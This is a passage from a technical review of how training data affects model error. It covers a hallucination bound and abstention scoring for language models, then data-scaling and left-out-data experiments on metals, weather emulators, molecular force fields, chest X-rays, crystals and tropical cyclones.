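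Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse than the bound when the training text contains errors or facts have several wordings. The bound need not hold for a poorly calibrated model, but they argue that ordinary pretraining produces good calibration in the limited sense the bound requires, since otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower its loss.

Because the theorem covers any learning algorithm, a larger model or better architecture cannot beat the bound while these conditions hold. More data lowers the bound only as fast as the seen-once share falls. For facts that the text repeats many times, such as the capitals of countries, the bound is close to zero and gives no useful limit on errors. Models can also make more errors than the bound requires. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and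 colleagues observe that most publications are mentioned many times online, yet models often invent references. They suggest that neural networks may be poor at storing such lists, which would be a limit of the model rather than the data.

An earlier version of the theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out questions and "I don't know" answers. *Innovation* (2026) gives a stronger form of that result. Under similar assumptions, a calibrated model's rate of false statements roughly equals the unseen share, rather than just being at least as large.

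Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation by training simple models, which predict each word from the previous one, on 10,000 film records. They varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0 to 50%. This slope of one half is compatible with the theorem because calibration also worsened. Miao and Kearns also made models deliberately overconfident about some facts by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut false statements by up to 40%. The reduction was statistically significant in six of eight settings.

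Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers are avoidable. For example, a program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" never invents an answer. This is consistent with their bound because the program is poorly calibrated as an imitation of text. In their view, false answers persist after later training largely because most tests give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. They propose stating a confidence target in each question. If the target is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, a right one earns one, and abstaining earns nothing, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

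The 2026 paper tested the idea on four leading models of the time with 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the question stated that abstaining would earn partial credit, equivalent to a one-point penalty for errors, the check raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. With penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a model that abstained on every question would have scored higher.

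## Experiments that enlarge the training set and hold the model fixed

To test whether more data helps a fixed model, researchers train the same network on increasingly large samples and measure its error on the same held-out cases. Ideally, only the number of examples differs between runs, but the amount of training usually grows too. Some studies also count repeated examples as data. These differences matter when comparing results from materials science, weather forecasting, chemistry and radiology.

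### Metals

Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, trained networks to predict how a metal responds to light of each frequency from the arrangement of its atoms. They calculated these responses for 201,361 metallic compounds from quantum mechanics, which took about 2.3 million processor hours. After setting aside a fifth of the compounds for validation and testing, they drew seven random subsets from the rest, doubling in size from 2,500 to 160,000 compounds, and checked that each had a similar mix of elements and crystal sizes. They trained each network, which had about 10 million parameters, from three random starting points and averaged the errors.

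A broken power law scored best of the four formulas compared for the resulting curves, under a criterion that penalises extra adjustable parameters. This held for all three networks, with error falling slowly at first and faster later.

| Network | Exponent below the break | Break (number of metals) | Exponent above the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of atoms, first version | 0.15 | about 52,000 | 0.42 |
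| Pairs of atoms, second version | 0.18 | about 42,000 | 0.39 |
| Triples of atoms | 0.17 | about 27,000 | 0.38 |

Ten times the data cuts the error by 29% to 34% at the lower exponents and by 58% to 62% at the higher ones. Halving the error takes roughly 50 to 100 times the data at the lower exponents and five or six times the data at the higher ones.

The fitted curves bend gradually, so no network had fully reached the steeper slope. For the first network in the table, the curve gives a 35% cut between 2,500 and 25,000 metals and a 48% cut between 16,000 and 160,000. Still, extending the shallow slope from 20,000 to 160,000 metals would have predicted a 27% cut, whereas the fitted curve gives 45%. A disappointing early trend is therefore weak evidence that more data isn't worth collecting.

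Großmann and colleagues suggest that with few examples, many parameter settings fit equally well, so the network learns only broad trends, and that past the break, the data covers enough kinds of crystal for it to learn the detail. Longer training could also explain part of the change. Every network made 500 passes over its subset in batches of the same size, so the one with 160,000 metals received 64 times as many updates as the one with 2,500, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the new metals and the extra updates.

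The researchers then repeated the experiment with networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. The error of the smallest networks flattened near 40,000 metals, as the three-term formula predicts for a model that has run out of capacity. At about 1 million parameters, the error followed a single power law, and in much larger networks the steepening returned. A laboratory with 40,000 metals could therefore conclude that more data was nearly useless, steadily useful or increasingly useful, depending on the size of its network.

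Großmann and colleagues conclude that the break is a real feature of the task, because the formula that best fitted all the sizes together still contained one. There was no break at 1 million parameters, which suggests that it also depends on the match between model and data. With 20,000 metals, adding parameters lowered the error up to about 5 million parameters, but hardly at all beyond that.

### Weather

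Researchers can add metals to a training set by running more calculations, but they can't produce more past weather. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF made by combining historical observations with a physics-based forecasting model. The physics-based model fills the gaps between observations, so ERA5 has a complete map of the atmosphere for every hour, on a grid with points a quarter of a degree apart (about 28 kilometres at the equator). The years 1979 to 2022 contain roughly 386,000 hourly snapshots.

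Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, used ERA5 weather data to study how model size and data should grow together. Their networks took in 71 atmospheric variables at each grid point, including temperature, wind and humidity at several heights, and predicted the values of the same variables six hours ahead. The training set contained about 333,000 snapshots from 1979 to 2016, and the validation set came from 2017.

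They set ten computing budgets, from 6 × 10^16 to 6 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, and trained networks of different sizes on each one. A larger network uses more operations per snapshot, so it can process fewer snapshots within the same budget. If the network is too large, training ends before it has learned much, and if it is too small, it runs out of capacity. An intermediate size gives the lowest error.

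Mapping this grid would normally require a separate training run for every combination, but the researchers trained each of fifteen networks only once. The networks had between 0.7 million and 457 million parameters. Whenever a network reached one of the budgets, the researchers gradually reduced the size of its parameter updates to zero, recorded the error, and resumed training from just before the reduction.

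With each tenfold increase in computation, the best network had 3.8 times the parameters and processed 2.7 times the snapshots. The squared error, which these networks minimise, fell by about 39%. This is equivalent to a fall of about 22% in RMSE, which is closer to what a forecaster would notice.

Subramanian and colleagues then extended the pattern to budgets 5 and 37.5 times larger than the largest in the grid. Based on the pattern, they trained networks of about 385 million and 1.24 billion parameters. Both networks came close to the predicted error on the training years, but their error on 2017 levelled off above it. A gap like this is the usual sign of overfitting.

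The 385-million-parameter network went through the training years about 6 times and the larger one about 14 times, so most of the snapshots they processed were repeats. Bryant and Liu's formula predicts such a plateau when a model keeps reusing the same examples.

The researchers infer that the most likely cause is the record's limited size and variety. To check this, they retrained the 1.24-billion-parameter network with stronger measures against overfitting. The gap between training and validation error narrowed, but the validation error settled slightly higher than before, so they stopped the run early. They acknowledge that better training settings might have helped, and they had not tried other learning rates at that size because of the cost.

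The inference is plausible but indirect, because the number of distinct snapshots was the same in every run. Training one network on 10, 20 and 38 years of weather would show how much the additional years help.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, saw no such limit in five existing designs. They trained all five on ERA5 for 1979 to 2020, with the same variables and grid, and tested them on 2021 with the same error measure. Every design's error fell as a power law in the amount of data processed, with exponents of 0.51 for Aurora, 0.46 for AIFS, 0.43 for Pangu, 0.36 for GraphCast and 0.34 for SFNO.

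These exponents can't be compared directly with the figures for metals. They describe squared error, whereas Großmann and colleagues measured absolute error. Ten times the data cuts Aurora's squared error by 69% but its RMSE by about 44%, and for SFNO the figures are 54% and 32%. Yu and colleagues also count every snapshot processed as data, including repeats, so their exponents partly measure how quickly a network learns during training and can't be used to estimate how much a fully trained network would gain from a longer record.

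The length of the runs probably explains why one study found a limit and the other didn't. Subramanian and colleagues report that the runs in the five-design study used at most about 10^18 operations, less than a two-thousandth of the computation used for the 1.24-billion-parameter network. A trend that is straight over short runs could still level off much later.

The combined error also hides differences between variables. Subramanian and colleagues found that ten times the computation cut the squared error by around 60% for pressure but only 35% to 38% for moisture. Yu and colleagues found that GraphCast was best at near-ground temperature and Aurora at near-ground wind, and they call the combined error only a rough indicator of performance.

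### Does design change the level or the slope?

An architecture can lower the error by the same factor at every amount of data, or it can make the error fall faster as data is added, so that its advantage grows. Hestness and colleagues found only the first effect, and many researchers expect the same elsewhere. If they are right, a design that suits the problem is worth a fixed proportion of extra data.

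Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) tested this view in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, using networks that predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom. Chemists use such networks as fast substitutes for quantum calculations. The problem has an exact symmetry, because rotating a molecule rotates the forces with it but leaves its energy unchanged. A plain network has to learn this symmetry from examples, while the layers of an equivariant network guarantee it for every orientation.

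The researchers trained four designs on up to 34 million molecules (about 920 million atoms), using each molecule only once. For each design, they widened the network until it filled the memory of one graphics processor, recorded the error on held-out molecules at each tenth of the run, and fitted the three-term formula. The fitted floor E was close to zero for all four.

| Design | Geometry built into the layers | Data exponent | Data term left after ten times the data | Operations per parameter per atom |
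|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | None | 0.31 | 49% | 2 |
| EGNN | Arrows that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 41% | 28 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 32% | 35 |
| eSEN | Finer directional patterns that turn with the molecule | 0.75 | 18% | 74 |

A head start would not explain differences this large. The model-size exponents rose in the same order, from 0.28 for the plain network to 0.82 for eSEN, and each nearly matched the data exponent for the same design. It is therefore most efficient to enlarge the network and the data in equal proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for language models.

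eSEN needs about 32 times as many operations per parameter and atom as the plain network, which might have cancelled its advantage. Even so, ten times the computation cut eSEN's error by about 60% and the plain network's by about 28%. On the fitted curves, GemNet-OC has a lower error than eSEN for budgets below about 10^16 operations and a higher one above that, so a comparison at a small budget would have favoured the design that loses at larger ones.

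Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the plain network the symmetry instead of building it in, by adding a penalty for wrong answers on randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The network's data exponent rose slightly and its size exponent fell, so the gain from extra computation stayed the same. Each training step took about six times as much computation.

Another test used only 1% of the molecules for training, with 100 passes over them. The plain network overfitted and stopped following its power law. Randomly rotating the molecules during training restored the power law, but the gap between the plain network and eSEN kept growing.

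It is less clear that symmetry itself is the cause, since the four designs also differ in other ways. GemNet-OC uses only distances and angles, yet its exponent is higher than that of EGNN, whose layers handle directions explicitly. The amount of geometric detail that a layer can combine may matter as much as the symmetry. The cleanest evidence is that eSEN's exponent for computation rose from 0.35 to 0.40 when the researchers gave it finer directional patterns and changed nothing else in the design.

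Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge contrary evidence from Brehmer and colleagues, who found that plain networks trained on rotated copies could match equivariant ones if they had enough computation, though on a different task. The networks in the force-field study were also small enough to train on a single processor, and the advantage might shrink in much larger ones.

Trikha, Chu and colleagues (2025) offer some support in *Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models*, a smaller study of inorganic crystals. EquiformerV2, which has the symmetry built in, had a data exponent of 0.242, compared with 0.052 for a plain transformer. Ten times the data would therefore cut the loss by 43% for EquiformerV2 and 11% for the transformer. But the transformers needed about ten times the computation to reach a useful loss, and Trikha and colleagues call their transformer results insufficient to demonstrate scaling.

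The metals experiment compared much more similar designs than the force-field experiments did. All three of its networks took distances or angles as inputs, which don't change when a crystal rotates, so they had the same symmetry. It therefore doesn't contradict the force-field results that, at 10 million parameters, the three networks had nearly the same exponents and adding triples of atoms only lowered the curve.

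The slopes did differ when Großmann and colleagues varied size and data together. Above the break, the exponent was 0.46 for the network that used triples of atoms and 0.37 for the one that used pairs. This is modest evidence, because the choice of fit changes the exponents by almost as much. The triples network's exponent was 0.38 when fitted at a single size and 0.46 when fitted across sizes.

The experiments suggest that a model's design affects both level and slope. The level differs between designs in nearly every comparison. The slope differs clearly when one design has built in something that another must learn from examples, as with rotation in molecules, and only slightly when the designs are close relatives. For the weather models, the difference in slope falls in between. Yu and colleagues found that GraphCast had the lowest error after 30 terabytes of data and Aurora after 100,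 so the best design for a laboratory's current data may not be the best once it has collected more.

### Chest X-rays

All the exponents above describe averages. In *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*, Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported results separately for each radiological finding. They studied two image encoders, networks that turn a scan into a list of numbers that a smaller network can use for a particular task. MedImageInsight, with 360 million parameters, learns by matching scans to radiologists' reports, while RAD-DINO, with 87 million, learns from the images alone.

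Both encoders had already trained on hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays. The researchers continued their training on 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million or 3.5 million images from the Mayo Clinic. They then froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on top of it, using the same labelled scans every time, so any improvement had to come from the encoder.

Each encoder's size stayed fixed, and both encoders trained for the same time at each amount of data. That time grew with the data, from 20 minutes for the smallest set to about 41 hours for the largest, so some of the gain may come from longer training, as with the metals.

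The average gains were small. The researchers scored each classifier from 0 to 100 by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is high when the classifier finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. With 3.5 million images, MedImageInsight's average over the findings rose from 50.3 to 52.8, and RAD-DINO's rose from 49.6 to 50.4. On the fitted curves, ten times the images raises the average score by about 3% of its value for MedImageInsight and 1% for RAD-DINO. The encoders differ in size as well as in how they learn, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the use of reports alone.

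Individual findings behaved very differently. These are the scores for MedImageInsight:

| Finding | Share of scans | Before extra training | After 3.5 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) | 10.4% | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 14.3% | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Air around the lungs (pneumothorax) | 2.6% | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| Rib fracture | 2.3% | 45.1 | 51.8 |
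| Congested blood vessels | 2.7% | 26.1 | 27.5 |
| Swollen lymph nodes | 0.35% | 16.3 | 20.2 |

The common findings had little room to improve, while several uncommon ones were still improving, which fits the argument that rare cases improve later. But rarity doesn't explain all of the difference, since congested blood vessels are about as uncommon as rib fractures and improved far less. Ilse and colleagues suspect that noisy labels caused several of the low scores, because radiologists disagree with one another and a language model extracted the labels from their reports.

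RAD-DINO's scores fell slightly for swollen lymph nodes and a raised diaphragm, even as its average rose. Ilse and colleagues warn that the average mixes tasks with little room left to improve and tasks that could still gain a lot from more data, and that raising the average much further might take billions of scans.

Gains also levelled off quickly as the number of images grew on a task with direct consequences for patients, identifying tubes and lines in the wrong position. Ilse and colleagues connected each encoder to a language model that writes radiology reports, then scored the reports by combining the share of misplaced tubes they caught with the share of their warnings that were correct. With all 3.5 million images, the score rose from about 30 to 41 for RAD-DINO and from about 30 to 33 for MedImageInsight. They think the gains levelled off early probably because only about 12% of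 the cases involved a misplaced tube.

The labels mattered as well as the number of scans. Adding labels for which tubes were present in each training image raised MedImageInsight's score for misplaced tubes from 33 to 37 with the same 3.5 million images. Reports often leave out such details, so more scans paired only with reports may not supply them.

Most of these tests used scans from the same hospital as the training images, and the other experiments in this section have a similar restriction. The validation metals had chemical compositions that appeared nowhere in the training set, which is stricter than a purely random split. However, they came from the same filtered collection, which contained no magnetic metals and no crystals with more than ten atoms in the repeating unit. The weather networks trained on years up to 2016 and were tested on 2017, when the climate was much the same.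 Like any fitted scaling law, these exponents hold only for the mix of cases used to fit them, which excludes magnetic metals and a much warmer climate.

Ilse and colleagues tested their encoders on two outside collections. On VinDr, a public set of chest X-rays from Vietnam, RAD-DINO's average score fell from 60.2 to 57.7 with more Mayo Clinic training images. They suggest that its original training happened to suit the Vietnamese scans and that the new training overwrote some of what it had learned. MedImageInsight rose from 52.0 to 58.9 on the same scans. These scores are noisy because VinDr has only about 9,000 images, and nine-tenths of them were used to train the classifier.

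The 3.5 million extra scans that made RAD-DINO worse at the task in one outside collection made it much better at tracing the outlines of tubes in the other. Its largest tracing error for feeding tubes fell, on average, from 38.9 to 24.8.

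## Experiments that test a model on what its training data left out

Scaling curves hold only for the mix of cases they were measured on. To learn how a model handles a kind of case missing from its training data, researchers remove every example of that kind from the training set, so they know exactly what the model never saw. They then train the model from scratch and test it on the removed examples. Two such experiments, one on crystals and one on tropical storms, bear directly on the scaling argument.

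### Leaving out elements and symmetries

Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, built more than 700 tests from three databases of calculated crystal properties. JARVIS had about 76,000 entries, the Materials Project 146,000 and OQMD about a million. Each test left one group of materials out of the training data, such as every compound containing a given element, every compound with an element from a given row or column of the periodic table, or every crystal with a given symmetry. The models had to predict formation energy, the energy per atom that a compound gains or loses when it forms from its pure elements. Lower values generally mean more stable compounds.

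The researchers scored five kinds of model by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the true values. A perfect model scores 1, a model that always predicts the average scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0.

Most of the tests were easy. On the Materials Project, ALIGNN, a neural network that represents a crystal as a graph of atoms and bonds, scored above 0.95 on 85% of the tests that left out one element. XGBoost, a much simpler method that adds up the predictions of many decision trees, did so on 68% of them. ALIGNN also scored above 0.95 on every test that left out a space group (a detailed symmetry class). Li and colleagues point out that a slight distortion turns a cubic crystal into one with a different symmetry, so a training set without cubic crystals still contains near copies of them.

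A score of 0.95 can still mean sizeable errors. ALIGNN scored 0.996 on an ordinary random test, and a drop from that to 0.95 makes the RMSE about three and a half times as large if the true values in the two test sets are equally spread out.

The models' success also depended on the element descriptions they received. ALIGNN normally receives properties of each atom, such as its electronegativity and its row and column in the periodic table, so a network trained without iodine still receives a description of it that resembles those of elements in its training data. In *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, Zhao and Li (2026) measured the effect of these descriptions by training ALIGNN with several kinds and leaving out one of six elements each time. They report errors in electronvolts (eV) per atom. In ordinary tests, Li and colleagues had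 found errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

| Element left out | No information about elements | A separate label for each element | Properties or periodic-table position (worst version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Iodine | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Boron | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.76 |
| Hydrogen | 2.64 | 2.76 | 1.88 |
| Oxygen | 0.92 | 2.83 | 0.75 |
| Fluorine | 1.05 | 2.83 | 1.20 |

Separate labels don't indicate which elements are alike. The network never trains on the missing element's label, so that label's effect on the prediction is close to arbitrary. In five of the six cases, predictions were worse with these labels than with no information about elements at all. Li and colleagues suspect a similar weakness in the language model they tested, which takes element symbols as text and did worst on most of the tests that left out an element.

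Part of the apparent ability to handle new elements therefore comes from chemical knowledge that people put into the inputs. But no single description that Zhao and Li tried worked well for all of hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine, the three nonmetals that had also caused the worst failures in the earlier study.

### Judging what the training data covers

Li and colleagues concluded that a test's difficulty depends on whether its cases lie outside the region the training data covers in the model's representation space. Leaving a named group out of the training data therefore doesn't by itself make a test hard.

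To locate the region that the training data covered, the researchers used the network's embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained network produces from its inputs. Crystals that the network treats as similar have similar embeddings. The researchers reduced the embeddings to a two-dimensional map using UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbours together. For each test crystal, they estimated the density of training crystals around its position on the map, and counted the crystal as outside the covered region if the density fell below a fixed threshold.

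When magnesium was left out of JARVIS, 76% of the magnesium compounds fell inside the region covered by the training data, and the network predicted the rest much less well. When oxygen was left out, 87% of its compounds fell outside and had an R² near 0, while the few inside scored above 0.9. Only 13% of hydrogen compounds in OQMD fell inside. When the entire fifth row of the periodic table was left out, 93% of those materials fell inside, a larger share than in any of these single-element tests.

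These percentages are rough because flattening the embeddings discards information, the result depends on the chosen threshold, and a network could mistakenly place an unfamiliar crystal among familiar ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that density doesn't closely track the error on individual crystals, although average error tends to fall as density rises. The method is more useful for telling easy groups of crystals from hard ones than for deciding whether to trust a single prediction.

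### Hydrogen: more data, larger errors

The researchers then enlarged the training sets while still leaving out the chosen element. In OQMD, they trained ALIGNN on hydrogen-free sets ranging from about 10,000 to a million compounds. As the sets grew, its error on other hydrogen-free compounds kept falling, as expected from the scaling argument, but its error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold.

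In the Materials Project, error on fluorine compounds rose as the training set grew from 100 to 100,000 examples, while error on hydrogen compounds fell at first and then rose. In the other hard tests, more data helped slightly or did some harm. A lack of capacity can't easily explain this, because the same networks were still improving on ordinary test cases. In the easy tests, where most of the left-out materials lay inside the region covered by the training data, error fell with more data.

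The hydrogen errors also became more one-sided. After training on 1% of the hydrogen-free compounds, ALIGNN's errors on hydrogen compounds clustered fairly narrowly around zero. With a third of the data, and then all of it, the errors spread out and shifted upward, so the network systematically overestimated formation energy. In a search for stable materials, this makes good candidates look unstable, and a laboratory might never try to make them.

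Li and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to the training domain and leave its root cause open. A small dataset may teach a network only broad tendencies, some of which also hold for hydrogen, while a large one teaches it finer rules that don't. As in the metals experiment, longer training may also contribute, since the run on a million compounds makes about 100 times as many updates as the run on 10,000. When Li and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, error in the hard tests usually stopped falling or began to rise after about 20 passes through the data. Stopping earlier might limit the harm, but a developer with no hydrogen compounds to test on wouldn't know when to stop.

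ALIGNN's predictions still correlated with the calculated values, at 0.7 for hydrogen compounds in the Materials Project and 0.9 for oxygen compounds, so the network could rank candidates to some extent. Li and colleagues suggest that a simple linear correction can address this kind of bias. Zhao and Li later fitted one using ten hydrogen compounds, and it cut the error from 1.62 to 0.59 eV per atom. The corrected error was still about four times the network's error after retraining with the same ten compounds.

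### The dispute over materials with five or more elements

An earlier removal test had seemed to support the scaling argument. In a 2023 *Nature* paper on scaling deep learning for materials discovery, Merchant and colleagues left crystals with five or more elements out of training and found that their networks could still predict them. They presented this as an emergent ability, one that appears as models and data grow.

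Li and colleagues repeated the test with their own models and disagreed with that interpretation. By their density measure, 92% of the crystals with five or more elements fell inside the region covered by crystals with fewer. The error on them was lower than on an ordinary test set. Earlier work had also shown that simple boosted trees could generalize in the same way, which weakens the case that this requires a large neural network. The error also fell smoothly as data grew, without the sudden improvement that the usual definition of an emergent ability requires.

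This is physically plausible because much of a crystal's energy comes from interactions between small groups of neighbouring atoms. A crystal with five elements contains many pairs and triples of atoms that also occur in crystals with two, three or four, so a model can learn most of the relevant interactions from simpler compounds.

But Li and colleagues' own results support part of Merchant and colleagues' claim, since more data steadily reduced the error on a group of materials that the networks had never seen. This is valuable in practice because no database will contain more than a small fraction of the possible five-element combinations. Ninety elements can form about 44 million sets of five, compared with about 117,000 sets of three. Li and colleagues also didn't test Merchant and colleagues' networks, so their curves can't rule out a sudden gain at a larger scale.

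The two groups agree that these predictions work but disagree about their implications. The five-element test is good evidence that more data helps with new combinations of familiar parts. It gives little reason to expect that more data helps with an unfamiliar part, such as hydrogen when the training data contains none.

### Leaving out the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to weather. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the historical record doesn't contain one. To create artificial gray swans, they removed strong storms from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, and tested it on even stronger ones.

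The researchers measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which falls as the storm intensifies. In ERA5, which is also FourCastNet's training data, a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) in the tropics corresponds roughly to a storm of Category 3 or above. They prepared five training sets from 1979 to 2015.

| Training set | Snapshots missing |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
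| No strong storms | All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, about a quarter of the data |
| Random | The same number, chosen at random from those without strong storms |
| No strong western Pacific storms | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in that basin |
| No strong North Atlantic storms | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in that basin |

The random set served as a control, to separate the effect of the missing storms from that of having a quarter less data. Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set from different random starting points, and each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors. They tested all 25 networks on the 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, which they treated as equivalent to Category 5. For every storm, each network made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions.

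The networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. They forecast the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well, but their forecasts of those storms' strength were much worse. The full and random networks tracked the fall in pressure fairly well, although they consistently underestimated the strongest storms. In forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms, a storm intensified for about a day, until it neared the 988 hPa limit of their training data, and then almost stopped intensifying. The pressure in their typical forecast barely fell below 980 hPa.

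In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random networks reached Category 5 pressure, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. Someone using these forecasts would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

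The failure was even clearer when a forecast started from a storm that was already very strong. The networks trained without strong storms weakened it, as if pulling it back towards the range in their training data. Across all 20 storms, none of their forecasts reached the lowest pressure that actually occurred. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

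The random networks performed about as well as the full ones, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the worse forecasts from the networks trained without strong storms. Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts broke a basic physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the winds in a tropical cyclone closely balance its pressure gradient. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, the full networks violated this balance about as badly as the networks trained without strong storms. These violations therefore don't explain why the full networks forecast the storms much better, and enforcing the balance in training might not help with unseen storms.

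### Learning from storms elsewhere

The training set without strong tropical storms still contained plenty of low pressures in the large storms of the middle latitudes, but these did not help the networks forecast Category 5 cyclones. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from the heat that condensing water vapour releases. Wind and pressure are also related differently in the two kinds of storm.

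Training on strong tropical cyclones from other oceans did help. Networks trained without strong western Pacific storms, but with strong storms from elsewhere, forecast intensification for every Category 5 storm in the western Pacific and predicted pressures well below 970 hPa for many of them. They were usually less accurate than the full networks but matched them on 3 of the 13 storms. Networks trained without strong North Atlantic storms also did much better in the Atlantic than networks trained without strong tropical storms from anywhere. So a storm can be unprecedented in its own region and still resemble storms in the training data. Li and colleagues found much the same with crystals, where the label of the group left out of training was a poor guide to how hard that group was to predict.

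A natural example is the April 2024 storm over Dubai, which in ERA5 brought up to 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over an area 100 kilometres on each side. The highest value for the area in the training data was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* that GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS model still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. FuXi's five-day forecast got the place and time right but predicted only about 25 mm.

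A model could manage this in two ways. It could extrapolate, learning from weaker storms near Dubai and extending the pattern. Or it could use what Sun and colleagues call translocation, learning from equally strong storms of the same type elsewhere and applying that knowledge to Dubai. Many such storms occurred across the northern mid-latitudes during the training period, and the heaviest produced 126 mm in 12 hours.

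To tell the two apart, the researchers trained GraphCast further on ten years of altered data. They capped the rain from similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm in 12 hours and left the Dubai data alone. The forecast for Dubai then fell to just above 30 mm, though it should have changed little if GraphCast relied on local storms. The model still predicted the winds and pressure pattern correctly, and its global accuracy in 72 other forecasts hardly changed.

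Removing heavy rain from the training data leaves a model without information, whereas capping it teaches the model, falsely, that certain winds and humidity never produce more than 30 mm. The drop is strong evidence that GraphCast uses what it learned from other regions when forecasting for Dubai, but weaker evidence that it couldn't have extrapolated if the heavy storms had simply been missing. Sun and colleagues accept that some extrapolation remains possible, and say that an unambiguous test would require retraining GraphCast from scratch, which they considered too expensive.

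Models can fail even on storms within the range of their training data. For five of the heaviest rain events from middle-latitude storms between 2020 and 2023, each with 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, although its training data contained heavier examples. Both the rarity of such storms and smoothing may explain some of this. A model trained on average error is penalized twice for putting heavy rain in the wrong place, once where it predicted rain and once where the rain fell, so it learns to spread rain out. FuXi's forecast for Dubai rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead, which suggests that its low figure came more from smoothing over longer forecasts than from an inability to predict heavy rain.

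### How far the results carry

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet, a 2022 model, because they had the resources to train it 25 times. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, which is reasonable but has not yet been demonstrated. Two evaluations from October 2026 challenge the broader pessimism about AI forecasts of extremes. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) finds that newer models that forecast a range of outcomes improved on ECMWF's tropical cyclone forecasts in several respects, and *Beyond the record* (2026) disputes the claim that AI models generally fail beyond historical extremes. Both evaluate models that were already trained, so they can't show how a newer model would perform if its training data contained no strong storms. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau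 and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 peer-reviewed studies and describes the evidence on events outside the training range as narrower than the evidence on other extremes.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more hopeful result from another removal test. The test removed 96 storm periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, from the training data of StormGen, a model that generates rainfall patterns. StormGen still generated many storms in the excluded range. Its task was easier than FourCastNet's in some ways. It received each storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm, and it had to generate plausible storms, not forecast how strong a particular one would become. The test also excluded combinations of duration and intensity, so the training data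 could still include storms that were very long or very intense but not both. In that respect, it resembles the test on five-element materials more than the one on hydrogen.

The materials results also depend on the training method. Li and colleagues chose each model's settings for accuracy on a random sample of the whole database, and partly to limit the computation needed for training. Choosing separate settings for more than 700 tests would have been impractical, and the usual tuning methods aim at ordinary accuracy. A method designed for unfamiliar cases may do better. In *Known Unknowns*, Segal and Netanyahu (2025) predict a material's properties by analogy, using the relations between known and new examples. In a search for materials with property values above the training range, their method found three times the share that standard methods found, with twice the precision. Predicting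 values above the training range is different from predicting properties for an element missing from the training data, but the result suggests that poor extrapolation is partly due to the method.

Adding data doesn't always add variety. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026) studied electro-optic materials, which change how they transmit light when a voltage is applied. It tested a model on materials missing from its training set at four stages of a growing database, and reports that success on these materials followed the number of distinct materials, not the number of records. This pattern is only observational, because the test materials also changed from stage to stage. It does fit the hydrogen result, where a hundredfold increase in compounds added no information about the missing element.

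Removing every example of a case creates a larger gap than developers usually face. Materials databases contain hydrogen, and real weather archives contain strong cyclones. Zhao and Li found that restoring two compounds of hydrogen or fluorine to the training set cut ALIGNN's error on that element by more than 75%. Removal tests are therefore a better guide to true gaps, such as temperatures higher than any in the record, than to cases that are merely rare.

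## Experiments that add selected or simulated data
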